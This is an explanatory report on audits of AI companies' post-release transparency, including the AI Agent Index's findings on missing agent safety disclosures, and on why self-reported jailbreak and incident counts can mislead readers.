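Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looks at what companies disclose after they release a model. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations. It rated their progress since 2025 on sharing four kinds of information: how people use their models, research on the effects on society, incidents and policy violations, and feedback from users.

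Partnership on AI rated progress on incidents and violations as moderate among the leading organisations and limited among the rest. Companies report child sexual abuse material, but the public still doesn't know how common most other misuse is. Partnership on AI also found that companies voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook broader harm to users and society.

The AI Agent Index covers products that many customers buy, such as AI browsers and office assistants. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes the latest edition. Researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, using public sources and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no data from outside testing for 23.

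Only four of the agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Many developers rely on the safety documents for the underlying model. But an agent also has tools, a memory and access to accounts, so a model that is safe in a chat window may not be safe when it controls a browser and can spend the user's money. Browser agents had the most safety details missing, at 64%, compared with 43% for chat agents.

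Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open developers are about their models. The Future of Life Institute cites the index's October 2023 and May 2024 editions as a baseline for the industry. Both came out long before Fable 5 and Astra, so readers can't use them to check the claims about either model.

### What a blank can mean

All four audits depend mainly on what companies choose to disclose. If a company reports no jailbreaks, it may have had none, failed to look for them, or kept them secret. The Future of Life Institute admits it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. It also can't verify individual claims, so it has to assume official reports are true.

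A company that honestly discloses its security problems can look worse than one that doesn't. The AI Agent Index found published security incidents or concerns for only five of its 30 agents. A cautious customer might avoid those five, but some of the other 25 may have had more serious problems that their developers never mentioned.

A count of jailbreaks found can mislead readers who don't know how much testing was done. In an invented example, one company pays for 5,000 hours of testing, finds 12 jailbreaks and publishes the number. A competitor with equally strong safeguards pays for 50 hours. At the same rate of discovery, the competitor would expect to find 0.12 jailbreaks, so it has about an 89% chance of finding none. If it finds none, it can truthfully advertise that its testing found no jailbreaks.

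Audits that give credit for disclosure reduce this problem, but they can reward a company for publishing many weak tests. Auditors could ask every company the same questions and require an answer to each, even if it is "none" or "we did not test this". A written "none" is more useful than a blank because a former tester or a leaked document could later prove it false. Outsiders can also run their own tests on every company's models, as FAR.AI did for its leaderboard, so the results don't depend on what the companies admit.
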